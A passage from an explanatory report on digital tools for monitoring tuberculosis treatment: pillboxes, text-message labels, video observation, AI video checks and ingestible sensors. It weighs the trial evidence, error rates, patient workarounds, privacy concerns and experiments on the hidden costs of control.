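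Tadesse and colleagues' trial covered 78 health facilities in Ethiopia and 3,858 patients. A third of the facilities used pillboxes, a third used labels and a third gave usual care. Poor outcomes, including a return of the disease, were about equally common with pillboxes (7.4%), labels (7.7%) and usual care (7.3%). Eight label users dropped out, compared with 21 patients in usual care, but the difference was no longer clear once the researchers excluded one facility whose area included a shelter for vulnerable people.

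The other four ASCENT trials were much larger. They compared the devices with usual care in the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania and Ukraine (Jerene, van Kalmthout and colleagues, *Effect of digital adherence technologies on treatment outcomes*, 2025). The researchers enrolled 25,606 patients and analysed 23,483 of them, according to *Researchers Unveil Ground-breaking Insights on Digital Technologies in Tuberculosis Care* (2025), a press release from KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation, the Dutch organisation that led the research. The researchers counted death, dropping out, treatment failure or a switch to drugs for resistant disease as a poor outcome. They did not follow patients after treatment to see who relapsed.

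| Trial | Device | Poor outcomes, device against usual care (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| China | Pillbox | 1.01 (0.73 to 1.40) |
| Ethiopia | Pillbox | 1.04 (0.74 to 1.45) |
| Ethiopia | Label | 1.14 (0.83 to 1.61) |
| Philippines | Pillbox or label | 1.13 (0.72 to 1.78) |
| South Africa (ASCENT) | Mostly pillbox | 1.19 (0.88 to 1.60) |
| Tanzania | Pillbox or label | 1.49 (0.99 to 2.23) |
| Ukraine | Pillbox | 1.15 (0.83 to 1.59) |

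A figure above 1 means more poor outcomes with the device. The Chinese figure is a risk ratio and the others are odds ratios, which are similar when the outcome is uncommon. All seven estimates are above 1, but every interval includes 1, so chance could explain any of them. The Tanzanian result comes close to being evidence of harm.

Patients who would otherwise have to go to a clinic every day would benefit if they could make fewer trips and still have the same chance of recovery. KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation makes this case, citing savings and convenience. But the trials do not establish that recovery is equally likely. In Ukraine, for example, the odds of a poor outcome could be anywhere from 17% lower to 59% higher with the pillbox. Usual care also varied. In Ethiopia, the pandemic had reduced daily observation to once a week or once a fortnight in the first two months and once a month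 after that, so the trial there provides little evidence on how the devices compare with strict DOT.

We can check whether adherence and outcomes changed together only in the Chinese trial and the earlier South African one, and in both they did not. In the five ASCENT trials, patients in usual care had no device, so nobody knows whether patients with a device took more of their pills than those without.

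### Why better records did not mean better health

Perhaps the Chinese patients with silent boxes were already taking enough pills. They missed 27% of doses, well short of the 60% at which treatment began to fail in Pasipanodya and Gumbo's laboratory experiments. If treatment still works in patients who miss nearly that many doses, going from 27% to 11% might do little for the average patient. The low recurrence rate supports this explanation. Only about 2% of the Chinese patients who finished treatment successfully fell ill again within a year. In both groups, though, patients who opened their boxes less often had worse outcomes. That may be because missing pills harmed them, or because people with chaotic lives both miss pills and drop out.

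Another possibility is that the alarm changed how patients used the box more than how many pills they swallowed. Drabarek and colleagues interviewed a 29-year-old in Vietnam whose box was silent. He took out three or four days' pills at a time, carried them in his backpack and set phone alarms for fifteen and five minutes before each dose and five minutes after. His box recorded only five to seven openings a month, so according to its records he was one of the least adherent patients in the trial. If many Chinese patients with silent boxes did the same, they missed far fewer doses than the records suggest.

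Liu and colleagues take this possibility seriously but have some evidence against it. In an earlier trial, they compared box openings with urine tests for rifampicin, one of the main tuberculosis drugs, and the two agreed well. They did not test urine in the later trial. Alarms do seem to affect how people handle the box, since ringing boxes had about 30% more "quick openings" than silent ones, perhaps because patients were trying to stop the noise.

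There is more direct evidence that doctors did not act on what they learned. Of the Chinese patients whose records called for home visits, 82% were reported to be getting the extra care. But village and township doctors visited patients on the intensive schedule an average of only 1.8 times a month, down from 2.2 before any change in care. Just over half of the patients who should have moved to DOT did so. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors failed to change how they managed patients after finding missed doses.

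Monthly reviews may also have come too late. Most of the poor outcomes in China were cases of patients leaving treatment, and a patient who left the day after his visit would be gone for four weeks before anyone looked at his record. But delay cannot be the whole explanation, because staff at the ASCENT clinics could see each day's record the next morning and their patients did no better.

Reminders cannot prevent some poor outcomes, and half of those in the Ethiopian study were deaths. Deaths among tuberculosis patients often occur in the first two months of treatment, and Tadesse and colleagues doubt that a pillbox or a label could do much to prevent them. They had also expected 17% to 20% of patients in usual care to have poor outcomes, but fewer than half that many did, which left the devices little room to improve on usual care.

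Two trials with better results gave patients more human help. In Kenya, patients got daily reminders and confirmed their doses by phone, and a research team contacted those who did not. Liu and colleagues report that this reduced poor outcomes by 68%, entirely because fewer patients dropped out. In Tibet, clinics combined pillboxes with health education and personal support, and again more patients stayed in treatment. Only 73% of the Tibetan patients in usual care did well, which left much room for improvement. Like studies of DOTS, these trials tested several measures together, so they cannot show how much the devices added. They suggest that a record of missed doses is more useful when someone has time to follow it up and when many patients would otherwise leave treatment.

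### A thousand days of text messages

Alacapa and colleagues counted 411,003 days on which a patient with labels should have taken her pills. For every 1,000 of those days, a text arrived on 763. Health workers later marked 192 of the other 237 days as doses taken and about 6 as doses missed, and left 39 blank.

When health workers reached a conclusion about an alarm, they recorded a missed dose only about 3% of the time. If those records are accurate, nearly all the alarms were false. But the records may undercount missed doses, because a woman whose nurse asks whether she took her pills last Tuesday may not remember, and she has an obvious reason to say yes.

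A urine test on a random day could show whether she had the drug in her body. Suppose that such tests showed patients had really skipped 100 of the 1,000 doses, and that on 20 of those 100 days somebody had sent the text anyway. (I.e. the total of 237 silent days is real, while the 100 and the 20 are invented.) The system would then do the following:

| | Text arrived | No text |
|---|---|---|
| Patient took her pills (900 days) | 743 | 157 |
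| Patient skipped them (100 days) | 20 | 80 |

It would catch 80 of the missed doses and overlook 20, a sensitivity of 80%. On 157 days it would flag a patient who had taken her pills, a specificity of about 83%. Even at those rates, two out of three calls would go to a patient who had taken her pills. If patients had skipped only 30 doses, and had sent the text on 6 of those days, nine out of ten calls would be mistaken.

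Pillboxes have fewer silent days, at 126 in every 1,000. One reason is that a box stores the record of each opening until it has a signal, while a text that fails to get through is lost.

Clinics can reduce false alarms by waiting longer before they send an alert. Jimah and colleagues did this by setting their alert at three missed doses within seven days. But a longer wait also delays help for a patient who has stopped taking the medication.

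### Working around the system

A 37-year-old man in Mukora and colleagues' study was carrying his pillbox in a shared taxi when it rang at nine in the morning. The passenger next to him wondered what was ringing in his bag. He was embarrassed, and when this happened he would open the box and close it again, which the box could not distinguish from taking a dose.

Jimah and colleagues name two common sources of error, neither of which involves any wish to mislead the clinic. "Pocket dosing", as the Vietnamese patient with the backpack did, makes adherence look worse than it is. "Curiosity openings", when people open the box just to look at it or see how it works, make adherence look better than it is.

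Labels can also produce misleading records. Some Filipino phone companies let customers send a free text only if they had at least one peso of credit, so patients who ran out of money appeared to have missed doses. One man worked in a factory that banned phones. Older patients often relied on a relative to send the text, so the record showed only that the relative had remembered. In *Factors related to the utilization of digital adherence technologies in tuberculosis care* (Tasca, Mganga and colleagues, 2024), a nurse in Tanzania said that the whole platform sometimes went down and every patient's calendar turned red. Some patients worried so much about lost messages that they sent the same text several times or went to the clinic to check, although the labels were meant to save them that trip.

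Stigma explains many of the other workarounds. ISRCTN's *Four-country evaluation of digital adherence technologies linked to a web-based platform* (2020), the registry entry for the trials, listed accidental disclosure as a risk before they began. People who see the box may guess that its owner has tuberculosis and, in some places, HIV as well. A 30-year-old man in KwaZulu-Natal was with friends when his box's alarm went off. They did not mind the noise, but he did not want them to know about his treatment. The 67-year-old who left his box at home for someone else to open was solving a similar problem.

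In evasion, the patient has not taken the pills but wants the clinic to think he has. The label makes this easy, and the wish to avoid home visits provides a motive. Leung and colleagues found that Filipino patients were keen to avoid such visits because neighbours might notice, and think this encouraged them to take their pills, but it would give them just as much reason to send the text without taking the pills. There is little direct evidence of how often this happens, since patients who deceive their clinic are unlikely to admit it to an interviewer. Liu and colleagues mention a small trial in Peru in which two patients left the pillbox group because researchers suspected them of misusing the monitor.

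A clinic cannot tell from the calendar whether a patient is evading treatment or finding a way to manage it, and the two call for different responses. A man who hides his box from friends may need a quieter alarm or a smaller container, but neither would help a man who throws his pills away because they make him sick. If the clinic treats both men as cheats, the first will learn not to mention his workaround. One Vietnamese patient told a health worker that he took his pills out hours before swallowing them. The health worker said that was fine, and at least one person at the clinic then knew how to interpret his record.

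Health workers also have reasons to make the record look better. A nurse who sees many unreported doses on her screen can phone the patients to check, or she can simply mark the doses as taken. Alacapa and colleagues warn that busy staff may be tempted to enter doses without checking, a complaint people have also made about paper treatment cards. They cite a trial of 99DOTS in Uganda in which the typical patient reported 58% of doses by phone. The figure rose to over 99% when doses entered by staff were included. Perhaps those patients took nearly all their doses and just forgot to report some of them. But a manager who sees only the second figure won't know that health workers entered about two in five of the doses.

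Many entries came too late to help anyone. When Filipino health workers entered a pillbox dose by hand, they typically did so 12 days after it was due. Across the five countries, 18% of label users and 9% of pillbox users had at least one gap of more than a week without a signal for which staff took over a week to record what had happened, or never recorded it. Some of the reasons were unrelated to the devices. The Philippines had moved tuberculosis staff to COVID-19 vaccination, South Africa had power cuts, and Russia had invaded Ukraine. Some staff may also have phoned repeatedly without getting an answer, but the records do not include those calls.

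### Feeling cared for, feeling watched

In interviews from several of these trials, most patients said they liked the devices. One Ethiopian patient said of the nurse, "She could have leave without calling but she calls me because she cares". A Tanzanian man in his sixties or older said that when he sent his daily text he felt "like I am together with the nurse". Nurses also noticed a change. One in Tanzania recalled that clinics used to hand over the pills and hear nothing for a week or two, even if the patient had side effects. Now patients thanked her for calling to ask how they were.

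These patients mostly valued the attention of a person. The Ethiopian patient took the nurse's call as a sign of good will because the patient knew the nurse could have ignored the missed dose. An automatic text cannot be a sign of good will in the same way, although some patients were grateful for those too. In Vietnam, staff were supposed to discuss the box's record with patients every month, but none of the patients Drabarek and colleagues interviewed reported such a conversation. These patients trusted their doctors deeply, but the box contributed little to that trust.

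Many patients were also comparing the device with daily clinic visits, which they found worse. Another Ethiopian patient remembered health workers forcing people to come in every day, and several said they could not have kept a job while doing so. Someone who has been through that may find a pillbox liberating, while a patient who would otherwise have taken his pills at home unchecked might find it intrusive. In the Philippines, fewer clinic visits also meant fewer chances for an acquaintance to see a patient at the tuberculosis clinic, so for some people home monitoring was more private.

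Health workers often said the devices had increased trust. A Filipino nurse said she did not supervise reliable patients much, because "We have built trust with each other". Tanzanian health workers said they could now trust that patients were taking their pills. Some of this is closer to assurance than to trust, since it depends on a green square. Still, the assurance seems to have made some nurses easier to deal with. Another Filipino nurse said her patients knew she was checking on them and found it easier to approach her.

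Fewer patients spoke of feeling watched. Mukora and colleagues write that South African patients followed the rules partly because they feared the clinic was watching and partly because they wanted to be healthy. An 18-year-old there said home visits made him shy and that he imagined people gossiping about him. Health workers may not always notice how much they can now see. One in Ethiopia praised the technology because it let staff follow a patient "from anywhere, including at night".

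The interviews probably make the devices look more popular than they are. Tasca and colleagues did not reach anyone who had stopped using a device or dropped out of treatment. Leung and colleagues invited two people who had refused the technology from the start, but both declined to be interviewed. Mukora and colleagues did deliberately include people who had missed many doses, and 15 of their 61 patients had missed at least four in a week.

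## Video, ingestible sensors and AI that checks pill-taking

A smart pillbox records that someone opened it, but not whether they took the pills. For more direct evidence that patients swallow their medication, clinics can ask them to film each dose or give them pills that contain a sensor. Some clinics also use software to check the films, so a dose can be recorded without anyone watching the film.

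### Video in place of a visit

In video DOT, the observer sees the patient by live or recorded video. With recorded video, the patient films herself swallowing her pills when it suits her, and a health worker watches the clip later.

*Smartphone-enabled video-observed versus directly observed treatment for tuberculosis* (Story, Aldridge and colleagues, 2019) compared recorded video with ordinary DOT among 226 patients at 22 English clinics. More than half of the patients had a history of homelessness, prison, drug use, or alcohol or mental health problems. The 112 in the video group filmed every dose, seven days a week, on a free phone with a data plan. The other 114 were supposed to meet an observer three to five times a week and took their remaining doses alone.

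The main outcome was whether a patient completed at least 80% of the scheduled observations in the first two months. In the video group 70% did, compared with 31% in the in-person group. Much of the gap came from patients who didn't complete even a week of observation. Only 56 of the 114 patients assigned to in-person observation got that far, compared with 101 of the 112 assigned to video. Among those who did, 77% reached the target with video and 63% in person. That difference is uncertain, because a software fault made about 7% of the early clips unreadable and the researchers counted them as doses seen. Without those clips, the figures were 67% and 63%. But over a longer period of up to six months, the patients who had completed that first week went on to complete 83% of their observations by video, compared with 61% in person.

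These figures measure how many doses were observed, and patients may still have taken doses that no one observed. Case managers told the researchers they had often agreed to a missed appointment in advance, or had decided to trust a patient to take the pills on his own. Each of these decisions lowered the score for in-person DOT. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many patients still had bacteria in their sputum at two months, completed treatment or dropped out, though the trial was too small to rule out a difference.

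New York City's tuberculosis programme was a harder test for video because its in-person DOT already worked well. Patients could meet the observer at the clinic or somewhere more convenient. In Burzynski, Mangan and colleagues' *In-Person vs Electronic Directly Observed Therapy for Tuberculosis Treatment Adherence* (2022), each patient was supposed to use one method for 20 scheduled doses and then the other for 20 more. Of the 216 who enrolled, 173 completed both periods, though 33 of them chose to keep the same method throughout. Staff saw patients take 87.2% of the doses assigned to in-person DOT and 89.8% of those assigned to video. The researchers set out to show that video was at most ten percentage points worse, and the result was well within that margin. But this trial also counted doses seen, and it covered only about two months near the start of treatment, before many patients feel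 well enough to lose interest. It excluded patients whose doctors wanted them to have in-person DOT.

The two trials suggest that video has a large advantage when patients won't turn up for an observer and a small one when they will.

There is some evidence that video also improves treatment results. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Digital Health Technologies in Tuberculosis Treatment*, combined 27 trials of digital technologies in a network meta-analysis, which can compare two technologies by how each performed against a common alternative. The odds of treatment success were 2.39 times as high with video DOT as with standard care (95% interval 1.18 to 4.75). If 80 of every 100 patients would succeed with standard care, about 91 would succeed with video (95% interval 83 to 95). Cheng and colleagues urge caution because the trials may have differed in ways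 that affect the result. A gain of that size would also be surprising, because in-person observation adds little to treatment at home.

The savings in staff time and money are clearer. In the English trial, each observed dose took about three minutes of staff time by video, 15 minutes at a clinic and 56 minutes in the community, including travel. Story and colleagues estimated that six months of daily video cost £1,645 per patient, compared with £5,700 for in-person DOT five times a week.

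### Software that checks the video

Watching patients swallow pills is dull work, and even three minutes a day for each patient adds up. AiCure, a New York company, developed a phone app to do it automatically. The app uses the camera to recognise the patient's face, so that nobody else can stand in, then identifies the pill and checks that the patient swallows it. It sends the time of each dose to a website for staff and alerts them to anything suspicious.

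Two small studies from 2017 provided early evidence for the app. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Reduce the Risk of Nonadherence in Patients*, Labovitz and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 28 stroke patients on blood-thinning drugs to use the app or to have no daily monitoring. After 12 weeks, blood tests indicated that all 15 tested patients in the app group were taking their medicine, compared with 6 of 12 in the other group. A blood test is a much better measure than an observation count because it doesn't depend on the app. But AiCure says that health workers could see the data and follow up at once when someone missed a dose, so the trial can't separate the effect of the app from the effect of the health workers' attention.

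Bain, Shafner and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Novel Artificial Intelligence Platform on Mobile Devices*, studied 75 people with schizophrenia in a drug trial. Participants could choose to have their pill-taking checked by an app, which 53 used, or by an observer three times a week. Among those who received the real drug and had blood tests, an average of 90% of samples contained it in the app group and 72% in the observed group. The difference could be due to chance. The groups were also not comparable, since many of the observed patients already had an observer at a care home or had joined the trial before the app was available. Some of the researchers worked for AiCure, which makes the app.

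The same study shows how much human work an "AI" check could involve. People reviewed the videos, with identifying details removed, for suspicious behaviour such as leaning out of view or spitting out a capsule. They flagged 19 of the 53 app users. Blood tests gave some support to these suspicions, with the drug found in 79% of samples from flagged patients and 96% from the rest. But the app's adherence figures matched the blood tests only weakly.

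Researchers have since planned larger tests. *The ReInforcement of adherence via self-monitoring app* (2023) describes a Korean trial with 1,042 heart patients. *Youth Ending the HIV Epidemic (YEHE)* (2023) describes a pilot that combines AiCure's app with payments to young adults with HIV. Tuberculosis research provides results on how often such software is wrong.

In *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the Monitoring of Medication Adherence*, Sekandi, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained several models on videos from 51 patients in Uganda. They used only the 497 of 861 clips on which three human reviewers agreed, which made the task easier than it would be in a clinic. The models recognised 93% to 96% of the clips in which the patient took the pills, but only 44% to 55% of those in which nobody did.

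The most realistic test so far comes from a clinic in Shenzhen, in southern China, which put such software into everyday use in 2023. Guo, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe it in *An Artificial Intelligence Supervision Program to Improve Video-Observed Therapy*. In each video, the patient must show the pills, put them in his mouth and swallow. One part of the program looks for the pills in individual frames. Another uses the images in 32 frames and the positions of 17 points on the body to assess whether he put the pills in his mouth and swallowed them. The program approves the video only if it detects both the pills and the action. Otherwise it alerts a health worker, who phones the patient.

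Two tuberculosis specialists judged 7,237 videos, which the researchers then used to score the software:

| Specialists' judgement | Software approved | Software flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps visible (5,653 videos) | 4,982 | 671 |
| At least one step missing (1,584 videos) | 433 | 1,151 |

The software flagged 73% of the incomplete videos and passed 88% of the complete ones, and 63% of the videos it flagged were incomplete. Guo and colleagues report the first two figures as a specificity of 73% and a sensitivity of 88%, because they treat a complete video as the thing to detect. The health workers had approved all 7,237 videos, including the incomplete ones.

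It is easy to be more accurate than people who approve everything. These health workers had up to 15 other public health duties, typically looked at a video almost a day after it arrived, and received extra pay if their patients' adherence was high. Patients also received about 90 yuan ($13) a month if they uploaded enough videos. So a good-looking record earned money for both the patients, who might be tempted to fake videos, and the health workers, who were supposed to catch them.

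An incomplete video is weak evidence of cheating, though. In at least 630 of the 1,584 incomplete videos, the patient put the medicine in his mouth and swallowed it but didn't hold it up to the camera first. These patients may just have been in a hurry. A patient can also pass the check by appearing to swallow the pill on camera and spitting it out afterwards.

Guo and colleagues also compared 158 patients whose videos the software checked with 149 treated before the clinic introduced it. Adherence and treatment success were about the same in both groups. The comparison may understate the software's benefit, because the clinic had stopped paying patients for their videos by then. But the share of patients who reported side effects rose from 36% to 68%, probably because health workers were phoning them more often. The software flagged about 33 videos per patient, and each flag was supposed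 to lead to a call. Many of those calls must have been mistaken, but they still gave patients a chance to mention side effects.

### A sensor in the pill

An ingestible sensor is a speck about a millimetre across, coated with thin layers of minerals and metals, inside a pill. Stomach fluid activates it, and it signals a patch on the patient's torso. The patch sends the time of the dose to a phone by Bluetooth, and the phone forwards it to a server the clinic can access.

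Browne, Umlauf and colleagues (2019), in *Wirelessly observed therapy compared to directly observed therapy*, tested an ingestible sensor and patch from Proteus Digital Health on tuberculosis patients in California. In 77 patients who swallowed their pills in front of an observer, the system detected 99.3% of doses, not counting days when the patch was off or disconnected. The researchers then randomly assigned 61 patients to the sensor or to directly observed therapy. When the sensor sent no signal, staff texted the patient the same day and phoned within 24 hours.

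The sensor confirmed 93% of prescribed doses and DOT only 63%, mostly because observers do not work at weekends. Once the researchers removed weekends, holidays and days when a doctor had paused the drugs, the figures were 95.6% and 92.7%, too close to show a real difference between the methods. All the patients said they preferred the sensor, though a few got a rash from the patch.

The studies provide less evidence about the opposite error, a signal when nobody has swallowed the pill. A 2024 review, *The performance of digital technologies for measuring tuberculosis medication adherence*, found that sensors detected at least 95% of observed doses but had no data to estimate their specificity. False signals seem unlikely, given how the sensor works. Missing signals are a more practical concern, because a patient whose patch has come off in the shower looks the same to the clinic as one who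 has stopped treatment.

In November 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first drug with a built-in sensor, Abilify MyCite, after rejecting it the year before. It combined Proteus's sensor with aripiprazole, the Japanese company Otsuka's established drug for schizophrenia and other psychiatric conditions. According to Citeline's *FDA Approves First Digital Pill*, its app also tracked patients' activity and mood.

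The approval established less than the publicity suggested. The label, which Medthority's *Abilify MyCite* reproduces, describes the sensor as "intended to track drug ingestion", but the FDA noted at the time that nobody had shown that the product improved adherence.

Schizophrenia was also a troubling choice of illness for the first such drug. Some people with schizophrenia believe that others are watching them or have put devices in their bodies, and a tablet with a sensor makes that belief partly true. A psychiatrist who wants to reassure such a patient has to explain that this pill does send data about him, and who receives it. The patient might accept that, or, to avoid the sensor, he might stop taking a drug that was helping him.

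Bain and colleagues' study is somewhat reassuring. People with schizophrenia used a camera app for up to six months, and 32% dropped out, only slightly more than the 27% of patients at the American sites without it. But the app users were stable and had chosen it over an observer, so we can learn little from the result about people who fear surveillance, or who agree to the sensor because they think they won't be allowed home from hospital otherwise.

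The European Medicines Agency records that the company withdrew its application for Abilify MyCite on 17 July 2020. The NHS's *Abilify MyCite (aripiprazole)* reports that the agency's scientific committee had concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the risks, and that the manufacturer could not resolve the committee's concerns at the time. In the United States, *ABILIFY MYCITE KIT*, from the drug database TheraRadar, listed the product as discontinued by March 2026. Companies drop products for many reasons, so this is not evidence that patients found the sensor intrusive.

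Doctors' plans for the data may matter more to patients than the sensor itself. In *Formative acceptance of ingestible biosensors to measure adherence to TB medications*, Vaz, Jose and colleagues (2022) showed a video about a similar digital pill to 50 people who manage tuberculosis treatment in India, most of them doctors. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through personal contacts. Three-quarters would recommend the pill, although 38% considered it an intrusion into patients' lives and 92% expected patients' reluctance to be a barrier. When asked who should see the data, 76% chose the treating doctor, 24% the patient's family and only 18% the patient. A patient who cannot see his own record cannot correct it, and he may reasonably wonder who benefits from it.

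If the data showed that a patient had clearly stopped taking his pills, 60% of the respondents would move him to in-person DOT. The sensor would then work partly as a threat, much like the Shenzhen system, where patients who upload nothing for more than three days in a row usually have to switch to DOT.

### Visiting patients who have not missed a dose

Nearly two-thirds of Vaz and colleagues' respondents thought the digital pill would be most useful for patients at risk of missing doses. Targeting the pill this way requires someone to identify those patients. Thomas Frieden, New York's former health commissioner, thought clinicians could not identify them, while the tuberculosis specialist Dick Menzies relied on risk factors to do so.

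Developers train a statistical model on the records of former patients, including details such as age, previous treatment and daily doses in the first few weeks, along with what happened to them later. The model finds patterns that tended to come before missed doses and uses them to estimate each current patient's probability of missing doses. The clinic sorts its list by that probability, and the nurse starts with the patients at highest risk.

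Bwambale, Amutuheire and colleagues (2026), in *Time to first and recurrent missed video directly observed therapy sessions*, followed 71 patients on video DOT in Kampala, Uganda, and looked for factors associated with the first missed video and with later ones. *TB-Related Stigma* (2025) used the same trial to study whether patients who felt more stigma at the start later missed more videos. Studies this small can suggest what to look for, but they would be a weak basis for ranking individuals.

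Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, ten of whom will stop treatment next month, and the nurse has time to visit 20. If she picked at random, she would reach about two of the ten. A decent model might put six of them in its top 20. Visiting those 20 would triple the number she reached in time, but 14 of her visits would still go to people who would have continued treatment anyway, and she would miss four who were going to stop.

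Past records can also skew the model's predictions. If nurses always phoned patients after two missed doses, and the calls worked, the records will show that people who miss two doses usually recover. A model trained on those records may rate such patients as low-risk, and if the clinic then stops phoning them, they may not recover. Success is also hard to measure, because when a patient at the top of the risk list gets a visit and keeps taking his pills, the clinic can't easily tell whether the visit helped or the forecast was wrong.

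A forecast changes the conversation between nurse and patient. When a nurse phones about an apparently missed dose, the patient can explain that the signal failed or that he took the pills late. But if she tells him that people like him often stop in the third month, he can only say that he won't. The prediction may also rest on facts he cannot change, such as having once been homeless. Phumeza Tisile objected that DOT assumes from the start that patients won't take their medication. When the clinic places a patient near the top of the list, it makes that assumption about him in particular, before he has done anything wrong.

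The case for acting early is still strong, because a patient who has missed a week of doses may be hard to find. But the harm from a wrong forecast depends largely on how the clinic responds. If a nurse mistakenly visits a reliable patient to offer bus fare or ask about side effects, he loses a few minutes and may be glad of the help. If a high score puts him on daily directly observed therapy (DOT), he loses a large part of his week because of how other patients behaved. Clinics can reasonably offer help based on a forecast, but they should wait for actual missed doses before imposing anything.

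### Company and judgement

Of the 173 patients who completed both periods of the New York trial, 146 chose to continue with video, split evenly between live and recorded, and ten chose to meet an observer in person. The preference for video was weaker in a South Indian study, where 52% of patients preferred it, according to *Patient-centered and technology-enabled strategies to improve tuberculosis treatment adherence* (Muniyandi, Abdul Salam and Nagarajan, 2026).

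A patient who takes her pills on video doesn't lose a morning's wages at the clinic or meet a neighbour in the queue. She also avoids staff like the cynical facility workers in Pakistan. If software checks the clip, she may not have to worry about a person judging her kitchen or her nightdress, although her doctor can still judge her by the record. The Shenzhen system deletes videos as soon as the software approves them and the rest after the follow-up call, which should reassure patients who don't want a clinic to store months of footage of them at home.

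Patients who already had little company may lose the most. In the English trial, 32 patients were left out because clinic staff thought they needed intensive face-to-face support or were about to drop out, the most common reason in the "other" category of exclusions. Burzynski and colleagues acknowledge that patients get social support from in-person DOT and suggest adding well-timed live calls to recorded video.

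A clinic can replace visits with videos without also having software replace the person who watches them. Story and colleagues' video patients met their observer for training, received personal messages from the service and could describe their symptoms to someone who would watch the clip. In Shenzhen, nobody needs to watch a video that the software approves. The software checks only that a patient shows his pills and swallows them, so a man who is losing weight and looks ill will pass every day if he does both. He still sees a doctor every two weeks at first and then monthly, but between appointments a health worker might phone him only if he holds a pill at the wrong angle. A clinic that saves an hour of staff time on each home visit could use some of that time to phone him anyway.

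## Experiments on control by people and by algorithms

Studies of tuberculosis care often can't separate the effect of being watched from the effects of the bus journeys or kind nurse that come with it. Economists and psychologists have run experiments that change one thing at a time, such as whether one person limits another's choices or whether the observer is a human or an algorithm. The participants were mostly students and workers, not patients.

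### A game about control

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) had pairs of people play a game for money. One player, the agent, started with 120 points, and the other, the principal, started with none. The agent could give the principal as many points as he liked, and the experimenters doubled whatever he gave. If he gave 40, he kept 80 and the principal got 80. An agent who cared only about money would give nothing.

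Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a minimum gift of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the session. Each agent said in advance what he would give with and without the minimum, so the researchers could compare the same person's choices.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift if left free | Average gift if controlled | Principal's average earnings, free against controlled |
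|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 50.2 against 24.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 46.0 against 35.0 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 34.8 against 50.8 |

Imposing the minimum of 5 halved the principal's earnings, and imposing the minimum of 10 reduced them by about a quarter. Only the minimum of 20 increased her earnings, partly because agents in the 20-point sessions were less generous to begin with.

A minimum makes some agents give more and others give less. Suppose four agents in ten would give nothing if left free and the other six would give 40 points each, an average of 24. A minimum of 10 gets 10 points from each of the first four, but if the other six resent it and give 30 instead of 40, the average falls to 22. If the minimum is 20 and the six still give 30, the average rises to 26. Control therefore raises the average when it forces a lot out of people who would otherwise do little, but lowers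 it when it forces out only a little and most people were already willing.

When one person controls another, the person being controlled can put in less voluntary effort. This loss is called the hidden cost of control, and in this game it is the points that the generous agents hold back. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. In another version of the game, agents gave more when the experimenters set the minimum of 10 than when the principal chose to impose it. This result fits Phumeza Tisile's account of taking her observer personally.

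The game is about restriction more than observation, though, because a principal who imposes a minimum does not see any more of what the agent does. A pillbox shows the nurse more but leaves the patient free to skip his pills. In both cases, someone has decided not to rely on the other person's good will.

### Later tests of the game

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the game four times with 476 students, using the two smaller minimums. Agents again held something back when the principal controlled them, but the loss was usually too small to make control clearly a bad choice. This result is much weaker than the original.

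They also asked their students Falk and Kosfeld's questions about how motivated they would be in some imaginary jobs, and got answers much like the original ones. The same kinds of people who accepted control in the game objected to it in the questionnaire. To find out why, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues ran the game with another 228 people who received a flat fee, so the points were worth nothing. This time the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits of control. People seem to resent control more, or act on their resentment more freely, when no money is at stake. This is a reason to be careful with surveys and with experiments that ask people to imagine an employer who tracks them.

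*Finding the Cost of Control* (2013) reports an extensive laboratory experiment in which control hurt the principal only when four conditions all held: people already expected agents to make a high effort; the principal imposed the control on her own, and it affected the agent more than her; the control was too weak to force much effort; and the agent did not control others when he played the principal himself.

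Most of these conditions hold in a clinic that monitors patients with pillboxes. The clinic expects patients to take every dose, and it decides on the monitoring without being subject to it. The box can't make anyone swallow a pill. Nobody knows whether the patients would monitor others if they were in charge. If the result applies to clinics, a clinic could reduce the hidden downside of monitoring by making the arrangement less one-sided, for instance by letting patients see how quickly its nurses respond to missed doses.

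### Behind the curtain

Games last an hour or so and involve strangers, whereas field studies follow people who have to go on working together. One of the best-known field studies, published in 2012 by the organisational researcher Ethan Bernstein, took place in a huge mobile-phone factory in China where managers could see across the whole assembly floor. Bernstein placed students in jobs on the assembly lines without telling the other workers who the students were. The workers soon taught them two ways of working, one for when managers were near and one for the rest of the time.

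One task was to put bar-code stickers on small protective covers and fit the covers to circuit boards. The official method was to do this one board at a time, using both hands. The workers preferred to put stickers on a whole tray of covers first, which one student thought was at least four times as fast. Whenever a manager came into view, they went back to the official method, and production slowed. The open floor let them see managers coming from a long way off.

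The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so they gained no money from the faster methods. The suggestion boxes on the lines stayed empty. The workers hid these methods because managers told people off for breaking the rules, and because the workers had no data to prove that their own way was better.

The factory's records also became less reliable. A whiteboard in front of each line showed its hourly production, and on one line the man who filled it in always wrote 240 without looking at the count on the computer. Another worker explained that managers would come over and complain if the number fell short of the target. The tuberculosis nurses who could mark a silent day as a dose taken faced a similar temptation.

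Bernstein then hung curtains around four of the factory's 32 production lines, chosen at random, for five months. Output on those lines rose by 10% to 15%. Because so few lines had curtains, some of the gain may have come from the workers' pleasure at being singled out, but it lasted longer than gains from novelty usually do.

The curtains hid the workers from managers but not from each other, and the factory still counted the phones they finished, so managers could see the results but not the methods. A tuberculosis clinic would find it harder to rely on results alone. Factory managers can count finished phones within the hour, but clinic staff may need months to learn whether a patient is cured, and by then it may be too late to help.

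But patients have their own better ways of doing things. The 29-year-old in Vietnam with the backpack and the phone alarms had worked out a routine that fitted his life. If his doctor had complained about his poor record, he could have done what the factory workers did and used the box just for show.

### Badges that record hand-washing

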